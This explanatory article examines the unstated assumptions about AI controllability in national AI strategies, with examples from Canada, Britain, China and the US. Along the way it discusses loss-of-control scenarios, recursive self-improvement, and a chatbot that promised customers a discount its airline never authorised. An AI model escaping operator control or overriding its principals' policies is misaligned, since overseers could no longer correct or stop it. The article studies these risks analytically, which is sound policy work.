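# Implicit assumptions about AI controllability in national AI strategies

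## National AI strategies and the three premises they rest on

A national AI strategy sets out a government's aims for artificial intelligence (AI) and the measures, money and rules it plans to use to reach them. Most strategies deal with research, computing power, skills, and the use of AI in firms and public services. Because the plans run for years, the officials who write them have to make assumptions about AI systems that nobody has built yet. The strategies depend heavily on three assumptions, which governments seldom write down: that people will stay in control of the systems, that harm will appear slowly enough for someone to correct it, and that those responsible for overseeing AI are able to do so.

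Governments have been publishing national AI strategies for about ten years. The American government issued a strategic plan for AI research and development in 2016. In a 2023 survey published by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, J.P. Singh, Amarda Shehu and their doctoral students describe this plan as the usual starting point of American AI strategy. Canada and China followed in 2017, and Germany in 2018. Chatham House, a British policy institute, counts Germany's strategy among the first.

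*Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) counts more than 80 countries that released a strategy between 2017 and mid-2025. *Strategising AI at the National Level* (2025), published in ETHOS, the journal of Singapore's Civil Service College, gives more than 60, and *AI's shadow global governance*, a researcher's article in Arab News, gives more than 70. The totals differ partly because the counts were made at different times and partly because researchers define "strategy" differently. Singh and Shehu's figure of over 60, for example, includes policies for single sectors. The OECD's wider register has over 1,300 entries, but it lists AI policy initiatives of every kind.

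Rich countries were the first to adopt national AI strategies. By 2023, two thirds of developed economies had one, compared with 30% of developing economies (excluding the least developed), according to figures on the trade platform eTrade for all. The European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report* notes that 24 of the 27 EU member states now have one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey, attributes more than half of the strategies new in 2024 to emerging economies. The report says its data record what governments have published, "policy intent rather than actual progress".

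Radu analyzed the strategies of 25 countries under eight headings, including public investment, regulation, ethics, workforce skills and the environment. The strategies steadily emphasized research capacity and computing infrastructure, and support for innovation dominated overall. No heading was devoted to controlling advanced systems, though that reflects Radu's choice of categories as well as the documents.

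### Strategies, laws, frameworks and accords

A government uses a strategy to announce what it wants. Unlike binding law, the announcement does not by itself create duties for companies. A later government can also drop it. Oxera (2026), an economics consultancy that maps AI policy, uses "law" for binding texts that a legislature has enacted and "regulation" for binding texts that a government authority issues without a parliamentary vote. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a law in this sense. It requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

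Safety frameworks usually come from companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, defines a safety framework as a set of protocols in which a developer specifies the safety or security measures it will take when its systems reach certain thresholds. Typically, the company promises to apply a given safeguard if a model turns out to be capable of a given dangerous task. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

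In a voluntary accord, governments or companies make promises that no court enforces. Sixty countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI at the Paris summit of February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign and faced no legal penalty.

Governments mix these instruments. On 23 July 2025 the White House released a strategy, America's AI Action Plan, together with three executive orders on data centres, exports and government procurement. The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the Commission published it to help companies comply with the AI Act, which is law. An assumption in a strategy can therefore end up in binding rules without anyone having examined it.

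### Why a strategy contains a forecast

In June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched AI for All, Canada's new national strategy. New Space Economy's *How Does AI Governance Work in 2026* (2026) lists its targets, which include raising the share of businesses using AI from just over 12% to 60% by 2034. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United Arab Emirates wants to be an "AI destination" by 2031. According to the OECD, the British government committed in 2025 to acting on all 50 recommendations of its AI Opportunities Action Plan, and it is aiming for £1.5 billion of public investment in computing power under the plan.

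These governments all have to start spending before they know what the AI of the 2030s will be like. Canada's adoption target, for example, depends on ordinary firms being able to direct, correct and switch off the systems on sale in 2034, because more adoption will be good only if they can. This is true whether or not anyone in the Canadian government has a worked-out theory of AI control.

National AI strategies are arguably less binding than this suggests. Singh and Shehu describe the 54 national plans they analysed as often "performative", written as much for an international audience as for domestic use. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile the Government AI Readiness Index for the consultancy Oxford Insights, find that many places still lack dedicated AI funding, and a plan without money commits a government to little. Officials can also revise a plan, and ETHOS urges them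 to treat strategies as frameworks that evolve. But relying on revision assumes that things will go wrong slowly enough for officials to see the need for change in time.

The assumption about control also has different implications for different governments. Iida and colleagues distinguish "model makers", the handful of countries able to build the most capable systems, from "model takers", which manage the effects of systems that others have built. A model taker can ban a product or refuse to buy it, but it has much less say over how a foreign company trains the next version. Its strategy therefore depends on control that others exercise.

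### Advanced AI, loss of control and recursive self-improvement

"Advanced AI" here means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their expected successors. General-purpose systems can perform many kinds of task, unlike a program that only plays chess. The term covers different systems as the technology improves, so the systems that were advanced when a ten-year plan was written will not be the advanced ones when its last funds are spent.

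At the end of 2026, the strongest AI systems write software, do research-level mathematics, use other programs as tools and work coherently on long tasks. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that these abilities together have made plausible the old and abstract idea that AI might build better AI.

That idea is recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn, with little or no human work. The mathematician I. J. Good described the possibility in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term "recursive self-improvement" very broadly, even when people still do almost all of the work. The developer Anthropic's usage is closer to the narrower sense given here. In *When AI builds itself*, the company writes that it delegates a growing share of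 AI development to AI systems, that it has not reached the point where a system designs its own successor without people, and that reaching it is not inevitable.

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for cases in which general-purpose AI is running without anyone in control of it, and people could get that control back only at enormous cost, or not at all. By control they mean the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including the ability to adjust or halt it. A chatbot that insults a customer does not meet this definition if its operator can take it offline the same afternoon. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a "passive" form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control gradually erodes without any system resisting it. Experts disagree widely about the likelihood of the active form; some think it implausible, while others take seriously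 outcomes as severe as human extinction.

### The three premises

An unstated premise is a claim that does not appear in a text but must be true for the measures in the text to work as intended. The measures determine what the premise is, whether the officials who drafted them believe it, doubt it or have never thought about it.

The **controllability premise** is that people will remain able to direct, correct and stop advanced AI. Similarly, a shopping centre's safety plan for an escalator works only if the escalator stops when someone presses the red button.

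The **gradual-harm premise** is that harm will appear early and slowly enough for institutions to respond before it is irreversible. Many towns add a pedestrian crossing after residents have reported near misses and a few minor collisions. Waiting for such warnings is sensible at road junctions, where the early accidents are mostly small and the town can learn from them, but not when deciding when to inspect a dam, because its first failure can be disastrous.

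The **oversight premise** is that whoever is assigned oversight has the knowledge, authority, time and motive to do it. A school that asks parents to check and sign the mathematics homework every evening relies on the same premise. The signature does little good if the parent never learned algebra, works nights, or would sign anything to get the child to bed, or if the child ignores whatever the parent says.

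These premises depend on one another. A government that plans to act once harm has appeared needs the harm to be gradual, but it also needs to be able to control the system, because acting means changing or stopping it. If nobody can stop the system, people can do little about even slow harm except watch it. A government that names an overseer needs a system that a person can inspect and halt, or the overseer will have no real power. In turn, an off switch keeps a system under control only if somebody notices the reason to press it and has the authority to do so.

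California's SB 53 shows that a law can explicitly address loss of control and still depend on all three premises to be of help. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that the law counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should identify, respond to and report. But a report can prevent further damage only if someone at the company has noticed the incident and is willing to disclose it, which is the oversight premise. Enough time must also remain between the report and the point where the damage becomes permanent, which is the gradual-harm premise. Finally, the people who read the report must still be able to do something about the system.

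Because the premises are linked, a single development could also weaken several of them at once. If recursive self-improvement took hold, fewer people would understand how the newest systems came about, the gap between generations might shrink, and fewer steps in the work would require a human decision. Whether that will happen is uncertain, but a government that treats the premises as three independent safeguards, each a backup for the others, is probably overestimating its protection.

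In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that later decide to restrain AI development will still be able to. He argues that the spread of hardware, continued progress in algorithms, and the release of catastrophically dangerous models could prevent it. Because researchers understand AI development poorly, he adds, it may be difficult or impossible to know when the point of no return has come. If so, the gradual-harm premise requires change to be visible while governments can still act, as well as slow. A slow change in who holds powerful chips may not look like harm to anybody. Barnett concludes that governments should act early to keep their options open, which he considers a relatively small burden. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely may find even that burden hard to justify.

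### Why state a premise that may be true

An unstated premise can still be sound. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review that covers AI systems able to act with some independence, finds only weak plausibility for loss of control scenarios. If that is right, a strategy can reasonably assume that AI will remain controllable, at least for now. The review still calls for continued research, because public bodies must divide limited resources among many risks. Their priorities already differ. South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Either choice may be defensible, but outsiders can judge it only if the institution explains what it has assumed about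 the risk it leaves aside.

Writing a premise down also lets someone check it. Suppose a strategy included the sentence "this plan assumes that operators can shut down any AI system in public use within an hour". An auditor could test it, and the government could decide in advance what to do if the test failed. Similarly, a lift has a sign giving its maximum load, even if the installer doesn't expect anyone to exceed it, so that the owner knows when the design no longer applies.

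Stating a premise helps somewhat with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is in may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for it may leave people exposed to serious harm. Stating a premise does not settle when to act, but it lets officials hold off on a costly measure while saying which observation would change their minds. A government that thinks loss of control is implausible can do this as easily as one that fears it.

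Every plan assumes that the electricity supply and the civil service will keep working, and a strategy that listed all such assumptions would be unreadable. The case for stating a premise is strong when informed people dispute it and a mistake would be hard to undo. The controllability premise meets both conditions, and the gradual-harm and oversight premises also matter most when a government may not get a second attempt.

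## How to find an unstated premise in a policy text

Officials rarely write "we assume that people will be able to stop these systems", so a reader has to infer from the rest of the document whether the plan depends on that assumption. This is easy to do badly, because critics can find a hidden assumption behind almost any sentence and defenders can always reply that the drafters never wrote it.

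Much of the difficulty comes from confusing what drafters assert, presuppose, demand and leave out. An assertion is a claim stated as true. *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Holland Michel, 2023) quotes one from Finland's 2019 AI programme, that AI may match or exceed people at most tasks in 20 to 50 years. A presupposition is the unstated premise, such as the one behind Canada's adoption target, that firms will be able to direct the systems they buy. A demand is a call to make something true. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (British Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", which is different from predicting that they will. Finally, drafters may leave a subject out. *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) examined official documents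 from eleven countries, the EU and several international bodies, and found that none used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which means AI with mental abilities as broad as a person's, or broader.

A demand or an omission is not enough to establish a premise. A government may demand control of AI while doubting that anyone can achieve it, and it may leave AGI out of one document because another covers it.

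### The negation test

A reader can test whether a measure rests on a claim by supposing the claim is false and asking whether the measure would still achieve its stated aim. If it would not, the claim is a premise of the measure.

One test of whether an assumption matters comes from military planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a guide that the research organisation RAND prepared for the US Army, calls an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in an organisation's plans. The guide applies this test to a draft of the Army's future doctrine. The drafters had assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces, and the Army had spent heavily to prepare for that. But it would have operated in much the same way alone, so the assumption was not important in this sense. The drafters had also assumed that American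 long-range weapons would be effective. The doctrine would have been in serious trouble if they were not, so this assumption was important.

Dewar and colleagues could ask the drafters what they would have done differently. Someone reading a foreign government's strategy usually can't, so testing a measure against the document's stated aim is more practical.

For example, the British release also describes a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to ensure that the country "acts before disruption spreads". The bill would oblige organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If disruption from an AI-assisted attack spreads within one hour, a report at hour twenty might still help to prevent the next attack, but it comes too late to stop the disruption from this one spreading. The deadline therefore depends on the gradual-harm premise. It does not depend on the controllability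 premise, because it works equally well whether or not the attackers have lost control of their AI tools.

The result depends on how the reader words the candidate premise. A fair reader looks for the weakest claim that would still let the measure work. Canada's adoption target, for example, requires only that most of the products on sale to ordinary firms be manageable. It does not require the stronger claim that every AI system will always obey its operator, which is almost certainly false.

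The reader should also check whether the policy provides for failure. A law that bars a system from sale until inspectors confirm that its off switch works depends on the inspectors' skill and honesty (the oversight premise) rather than on every system having a working switch (the controllability premise).

### Working back from the measures

A reader can negate a claim only after someone has thought of it. Assumption-based planning, a method Dewar and colleagues developed, is meant to help with this. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, keep the important ones, and ask which of those are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could overturn them within the period the plan covers. Canada's target runs to 2034, so the question there is whether anything could plausibly overturn the assumption of human control by then. Important assumptions that aren't vulnerable, such as that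 the sun will rise, need no further attention, which keeps the list short.

Dewar's later book *Assumption-Based Planning* calls the important assumptions "load-bearing" and explains the remaining steps with a dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan depends on good weather, so a forecast of rain is a signpost, a warning that an assumption is failing. Phoning ahead to reserve the table is a shaping action, which makes an assumption more likely to hold. Asking a neighbour in advance to lend you a car in case yours breaks down is a hedging action, which prepares for an assumption to fail.

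The first step is the hardest, because the assumptions most worth finding are often implicit. Dewar and colleagues advise looking for statements that reflect a choice, such as "We will stress offensive operations." A reader can then ask what kind of world would make that choice right. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals little, since no army would plan to produce bad ones. A promise of "trustworthy AI" is similarly uninformative, but a decision to fund data centres before inspectors is informative because the government could reasonably have chosen otherwise.

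To show that drafters rely on an unstated premise, the reader looks for where the plan depends on it, what would go wrong in the plan without it, and whether the drafters say what to do if it fails. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the Army's draft, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. Among the examples they published, only the implicit ones were arguably important. They also distinguish implicit assumptions that planners have not recognised from those that planners have suppressed, such as the assumption that there would still be a separate Army in fifteen years. Similarly, a minister may know that a plan depends on foreign companies controlling their systems but see no advantage in stating it.

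Planners can be surprised by their own assumptions. Dewar recalls suggesting in late 2000 to a manufacturer's head of planning that the firm's plans assumed continued economic growth. The man seemed taken aback, then agreed that it would be prudent to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the firm had finished doing so.

The political scientist Carol Bacchi also starts from what a policy proposes, but asks what it implies about the problem. *Introducing the 'What's the Problem Represented to be?' approach* (Bacchi, 2012) gives the example of training courses meant to improve women's chances of promotion. Proposing such courses implies that women's lack of training is holding them back. Readers then ask what assumptions underlie this view of the problem, how it came about, what it leaves unquestioned, what effects it has, and how people have spread, defended or challenged it.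 Finally, they put the same questions to their own proposals. The assumptions that matter most are often ones the policy makers have never examined, so Bacchi is not looking for deliberate spin.

Bacchi (2025) recommends Bao-Chau Pham and Sarah Davies's study of the EU's AI Act as a model of the method. They started with the risk tiers into which the Act sorts AI systems and worked back through EU policy documents from 2018 to 2021, reading and coding them several times. The tiers implied two problems, that Europe needs AI in order to be productive and that some AI threatens its citizens' rights. Sorting systems by risk allowed the European Commission to hold both views. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, applied parts of the method to American, European and Chinese policy. They concluded that American policy treats the problem as an "innovation gap", European policy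 as a "trust deficit" and Chinese policy as a "stability risk". They chose prominent documents, so these labels are an interpretation of well-known texts and not a survey.

Bacchi's most useful question here is what a proposal leaves unquestioned. If a government's proposals are mostly about chips, skills and adoption, they imply that the country has too little AI, and they don't require anyone to work on control. But the method cannot show whether that is a mistake. Bacchi holds that there are no problems as such, only representations of them. She denies that this makes one truth as good as another, but finding out whether an operator can shut a system down also requires engineering evidence. *Introducing "What's the Problem Represented to be?"* (Bacchi, 2021) lists criticisms of the method for discussion, including that it gives too little direction on how to proceed and that it should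 cover the implementation of policy as well as its wording.

Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma (2022), in *Reflections on the human role in AI policy formulations*, look for "tacit commitments" in how policies are implemented. They analysed the concepts in twelve AI strategies collected up to May 2020, including those of the United States, China, India and the EU. For each strategy, they compared the role the drafters give to people (description) with the way the measures put that role into practice (operationalisation). India's drafters promised "AI for all" but neglected usability and users' experience. From this, Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma infer that the drafters tacitly saw people as objects of technological development, with no real part in it. All twelve strategies also called for explainable AI, but many reduced this to technical transparency, even though a regulator can have full access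 to a system's inner workings and still not understand them.

A gap between what a strategy describes and the means it sets out for achieving it is weaker evidence when the document is only a first sketch, and Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma accept that strategies change as governments carry them out. Comparing the two is still quick and useful, because a reader who finds "human control" in a strategy can look for the budget line, office or legal power that is supposed to provide it.

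Holland Michel, writing for Chatham House, offers a rubric that officials can apply to their own drafts. They should flag each assumption, consider its consequences and the case against it, ask whose interests it serves, consider alternatives, and plan for the worst outcome. If a programme depends on steady growth in AI performance, for instance, they should work out what they would lose if that growth stopped. Knowing whose interests an assumption serves can explain why it is popular without showing whether it is true. For example, AI companies profit from the belief that their products are controllable, but that belief may still be correct.

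He tried the rubric on four common assumptions: that AI has unlimited potential to do what human intelligence does, that more data makes for better AI, that states are in a race, and that engineers can encode ethics in a machine. In 2023 he argued against the first, saying that AI could imitate only narrow facets of intelligence in narrow tasks. That argument has held up poorly because the strongest systems now do research-level mathematics, so counterarguments need review dates as much as assumptions do.

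### The first British guardrail

Burnham's announcement of 30 November 2026 is short enough to examine in full. He wants governments to agree on four guardrails. The first is that "AI does what we want" and that people can notice when something goes wrong and step in. The other three concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

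The first guardrail is a demand, though it is worded as a statement of fact in the present tense. It appears in a list of points on which Burnham is seeking agreement, so anyone who quoted it alone as proof that the British government believes AI is under control would be misreading it.

For people to meet the second half of the guardrail, at least the following must be true:

1. Somebody has decided what "we" want in enough detail to recognise a departure from it, even though developers, users and governments may want different things.
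2. A system that is going wrong leaves signs that people or their instruments can detect.
3. Someone is looking for the signs, understands them and is willing to report them (the oversight premise).
4. The signs appear while there is still time to prevent irreversible damage (the gradual-harm premise).
5. There is a way to stop or correct the system, and it works on every copy that matters (the controllability premise).
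6. Someone who learns of the trouble has the authority to use it, even if the developer or the computers are abroad (the oversight premise again).
7. Stopping the system does not do worse harm than leaving it on, as it might in a hospital that could no longer run without it.

If any one of these premises is false, the guardrail fails. For example, an inspector might spot a fault on Monday but be unable to step in until a court order arrives on Friday.

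A demand for control arguably presupposes that control is achievable. A sincere demand makes sense only if the people who receive it can comply, which philosophers express as "ought implies can". It makes no sense, for example, to ask a neighbour to stop the rain. Burnham asks governments to ensure that humans always keep control, and so seems to assume that governments can do this.

However, people can often comply with a safety rule by not doing what it restricts. A rule that no lift may carry passengers until its brakes pass inspection does not assume that all brakes will pass, because the owner can keep a faulty lift shut. Governments could likewise comply with Burnham's principle by preventing anyone from building a system that people could not control. On this reading, the principle assumes only that governments and companies can refrain from building such systems, which is a claim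 about politics more than about machines. Barnett's warning that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI development casts doubt on that claim too, but this is a separate issue from whether people could control the systems once built.

The Prime Minister's Office release gives some support to the second reading. Burnham warned that AI might improve itself "in ways that we can't fully understand or guarantee we could control", so he was not taking control for granted.

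Alongside the demand, the government announced that its AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion and is offering to evaluate companies' models. The Budget adds £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Much of this would help people to tell when AI is going wrong. But the release does not identify anyone with the power to halt a system, or include a rule for a system that cannot meet the guardrail. In Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma's terms, the drafters describe stepping in without operationalising it. Applying Bacchi's questions also shows that the proposals imply the problem is a lack of agreement and openness, and do not address whether anyone has a method of control that an agreement could require.

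If no such method exists for the most capable systems, the tests might reveal this, but nothing in the announced measures would then keep people in control. The measures therefore rest on the controllability premise, even though the Prime Minister openly doubts it. This finding applies only to the release. The standards are due before the G20 meeting in Miami, and if they include a rule for systems that fail the tests, the measures will depend less on the premise.

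### What large text studies can show

Few people have time to read hundreds of documents in this way, so researchers who compare many countries use computers. The Stimson Center study, by a team from George Mason University, covered 213 documents from 54 countries. The team used LDA, a technique that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each group a document contains. Researchers then interpret the groups as topics. The team found no grand strategy common to all countries. Governments combined similar elements in different ways, and some formed clusters, including one around the United Kingdom and a Latin American one in which Spain was prominent. In a separate run on countries with departmental plans, the team found documents on data and governance in 30 of 38 countries.

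LDA ignores word order, so it treats "people will control machines" and "machines will control people" as identical. It can show that governments write about control, but not whether they claim that people will have it, demand it or doubt it.

*How countries write their AI futures*, a 2026 LSE Business Review article by Antoine and Chalmers, scored the latest flagship strategy of each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring did not rely on keywords, so two strategies could score alike while using different vocabulary. The strategies fell into four clusters, which did not match the familiar American, European and Chinese models. The United States shared a cluster with Bangladesh and Brazil, China with India and Japan, and Germany with Saudi Arabia. These results are good evidence about priorities but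 not about control, which was not one of the themes. They also depend on which document is chosen for each country. Antoine and Chalmers used America's 2025 Action Plan and note that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on their map.

Studies of a single country can combine counting with closer reading. Schiff used both on 63 American federal AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020 and found very little in them about events or indicators that would draw attention to social and ethical concerns.

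Koundouri and colleagues come closest to the subject of control. They measured how often ten keywords appear in official AI documents. "Risk" makes up 0.885% of the words in the Australian texts and 0.046% in the Chinese ones. "AGI" never appears. From this they cautiously suggest that lawmakers may believe either that existing laws are adequate for AGI or that special laws can wait until it arrives.

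Koundouri and colleagues' choice of documents allows a simpler explanation for the silence they found on artificial general intelligence (AGI). For the United States, they used two memoranda on how federal agencies should use and buy AI, which are unlikely places to discuss AGI. For Britain, they used the 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan and a House of Lords bill, but not the earlier National AI Strategy, in which, as Holland Michel notes, the government called it critical to "take seriously the possibility of AGI". The silence reflects the scope of the documents at least as much as anyone's beliefs. It would point to an unstated premise only if some measure in those documents would fail if AGI arrived, and a word count cannot establish that.

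### Fair reading and translation

Even careful critics sometimes read uncharitably. Holland Michel cites that British sentence as evidence that some governments assume, as a matter of policy, that AI will keep improving until it reaches AGI. But a government can take a possibility seriously without assuming that it will happen.

Readers also tend to find the premises they are looking for. Someone who fears loss of control may see complacency in every adoption target, while someone who finds it implausible may see only sensible brevity. Bacchi's instruction to question one's own proposals helps a little. Dewar offers a more practical remedy: showing the list of assumptions to someone with a different perspective and saying that these are all the load-bearing ones the planners could think of. Someone who disagrees about the risk is a good choice because they will quickly notice a premise that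 the measure doesn't need.

Translation can create or hide a premise without anyone intending it. Holland Michel counts a 2019 Russian presidential decree among the texts that anticipate AGI, but Koundouri and colleagues, using the same English translation, report that it does not mention the term. A search for one expression can easily miss an idea that the drafters or their translator put in other words. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking officials often treat as separate fields with separate agencies. In the keyword counts for China, "safe" makes up 0.139% of the words and "secure" does not appear. That difference may reflect the translator's choices more than Chinese policy.

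## What governments mean when they call AI controllable

Officials who call AI "controllable" may have any of four things in mind:

- Operator control: the people running a given system can stop or correct it.
- Developer control: the company that builds a model can make it behave as intended.
- State control: a government commands the technology its country depends on, including the chips, the software and the firms that make them.
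- Societal control: a society can still decide how far to develop and use AI.

The controllability premise mainly concerns operators and developers, because they direct, correct and stop particular systems. A minister who promises "controllable AI" and means that domestic firms will make the chips is not saying whether operators and developers can control the systems.

Operator control is the easiest kind to check, since someone can press the button and see what happens. Developer control is harder. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that nobody writes AI models line by line, so developers have much less power to design specific behaviours than they do with ordinary software. Outsiders also struggle to judge how well developers control their models. Under very light federal regulation, American companies largely decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour.

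### Control by whom, and of what

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people write at length about losing control without first defining control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Nobody controls winning the lottery either, because nobody can do it reliably without cheating.

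According to Chin and colleagues, someone who wants control needs four things. They must be able to set and change goals, and they need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called "requisite variety". Finally, the parts of their system must not work against each other. A heating system that measures the temperature once a day lacks capacity, however powerful its boiler, because the room can get too cold between readings.

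For reading policy, the most useful point in their account is that control always depends on who has it and at what level. If a delivery driver skids and loses control of a truck, the company can send a replacement, so it may still control its deliveries. If an earthquake stops most of the drivers, the company loses control of its deliveries too. If a driver steals the load, the company has lost control of that delivery even though the driver fully controls the truck.

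Chin and colleagues use "loss of control" more broadly than Bengio and colleagues do. They include cases in which people lose control of something they care about without any AI system gaining it, as when forged evidence overwhelms a court. By their own account, people who miss trains have lost control, so no government could keep a promise to prevent all loss of control in this sense. They reply that control at every level isn't necessary, and that what matters is whether a failure spreads to more important goals and whether anyone can recover from it.

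### How one kind of control can fail while another holds

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy did not allow. The airline could presumably have taken the chatbot offline at any time, so it had operator control. But nobody had made the chatbot follow the policy reliably, so developer control had failed.

Operator control can also exist without state control. A hospital that uses an American model can stop using it at any time, but the hospital's government can't make the American company keep supplying it. Many countries face this risk, because by late 2025 three American companies supplied an estimated 88% of the models that businesses access through the developer's servers, according to figures that Chin and colleagues cite.

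Scientific publishing is an example of operator control without societal control within one community. Any researcher who uses a chatbot to write a paper can close it, but together these researchers have produced more low-quality papers than moderators could handle. One large open-access archive responded by requiring computer science survey articles to pass peer review elsewhere first. The community could still set limits, but it did so only after the surge in papers had begun.

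State control does not guarantee developer control. A country could make its own chips, train its own models on them and depend on no foreign suppliers, yet its engineers might still be unable to explain why a model gave a certain answer.

An AI system that works exactly as intended can be under its developers' control but not society's. In a 2023 field experiment on about 5,000 users of the social network X, switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. If the engineers wanted the feed to hold people's attention and it did, the feed worked as intended, yet it also changed users' views in a way that perhaps nobody chose. One experiment can't show that a society has lost the ability to decide about AI, but it shows how a system could weaken that ability while doing what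 its developers intended.

Finally, state control and societal control of AI can each exist without the other. A government might command every chip factory and AI company in the country but give its citizens no say in how it uses them. Citizens of a country with no AI industry can still vote to keep facial recognition out of their schools.

An official asked whether AI is under control can therefore truthfully answer "yes" and still leave a false impression. The questioner should also ask who has control and what exactly they control.

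### "Controllable" in Chinese policy

Two Chinese phrases are especially hard to translate. Translators usually render *anquan kekong* as "secure and controllable", although "safe and controllable" is equally possible. They translate *zizhu kekong* as "indigenous and controllable" or "self-controllable".

*Zizhu* is mostly about dependence on other countries. *Lexicon* (2022), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, discusses the related slogan *zizhu chuangxin*, which translators give as either "indigenous innovation" or "independent innovation". The slogan dates from the 1990s but draws on Mao Zedong's drive for self-reliance after China's split with the Soviet Union. In 2018, after American sanctions on technology, Xi Jinping warned that core technologies from abroad "may not be available when needed". The researcher Jeffrey Ding notes that a narrow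 reading of the slogan emphasizes reducing reliance on foreign suppliers and goes with more state control over technological development. A broader reading also allows Chinese firms to adapt imported technology, but neither reading concerns whether operators can control their machines.

Chinese leaders talk about control in the same way. IGCC's *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* (2024), a glossary from a University of California institute, quotes Xi on the need to "control key and core technologies in our own hands". In a 2006 plan, before Xi took power, China's State Council argued that "real core technologies cannot be bought" in areas vital to the economy and national security. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Key Core Technologies* explains that the planners thought China needed home-grown technology to have sovereign control over its economic development.

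*China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, by the law firm Zhong Lun, notes the emphasis on "self-controllable" technology. It also warns that a multinational in a critical sector might face an investigation for moving a production line from China to Southeast Asia. The concern is plainly who can cut off whose supplies. A Chinese model that ignored its operators could still count as "self-controllable" in this sense if Chinese firms had built it with Chinese parts.

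"Secure and controllable" is more ambiguous, as the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (July 2017) illustrates. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the plan contains the word "controllable" three times but never the phrase "indigenous and controllable".

The first use follows a list of worries about jobs, privacy, law, economic security and social stability, in a call to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". "Controllable" here refers to the course of AI's development and its effects on the country, which is a matter of state authority and perhaps of societal control.

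The phrase next appears in a passage on linking research, products and industry, where the drafters want China to occupy the "technological commanding heights" and to ensure that "applications are secure and controllable". This could equally refer to operators and developers, since people run applications, or to foreign suppliers, given the mention of commanding heights.

In the last case, the drafters want to keep AI development within "secure and controllable" bounds by watching its impact on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. They also propose test methods, safety certification, and supervision of algorithms from design to use. The passage is still about officials supervising an industry, although these measures do concern how systems behave.

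The translation also uses "control" in many passages about machines doing the controlling, such as "autonomous control" of cars and ships. The concern about foreign suppliers appears in passages that don't use the word "controllable", such as the drafters' admission that China lags behind developed countries in core algorithms and high-end chips, among other things.

The drafters may come closest to addressing loss of control when they promise to study "robot alienation" as a problem common to all countries. They don't explain the term. In Marxist writing, alienation is what happens when people's own creations come to dominate them, so the drafters may have meant something similar, but one phrase is not enough to be sure. China's safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025 deal with the behaviour of models more directly.

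The plan's measures, rather than its use of the word "controllable", depend on the assumption that AI can be controlled. The plan calls for AI to help courts analyse cases, support security at nuclear power plants, and "take the initiative in decision-making and reactions" in the management of society. These measures would defeat their own purpose if operators could not correct the systems.

The timetable supports the same reading. It set targets of a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020 and "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025. Taken literally, it would have China spend years using AI before fully developing the means to assess and control it. That is reasonable if the early systems are easy to manage and their mistakes are small.

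### What America's AI Action Plan says about control

The White House introduces *America's AI Action Plan*, of July 2025, by saying that the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. But the plan doesn't take control for granted, at least where developers are concerned. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy published by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, says that the inner workings of the most advanced systems "are poorly understood". Technologists often can't explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict.

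America's AI Action Plan proposes a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. It would also give these subjects priority in the next national research plan and set up a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses, including in "use control".

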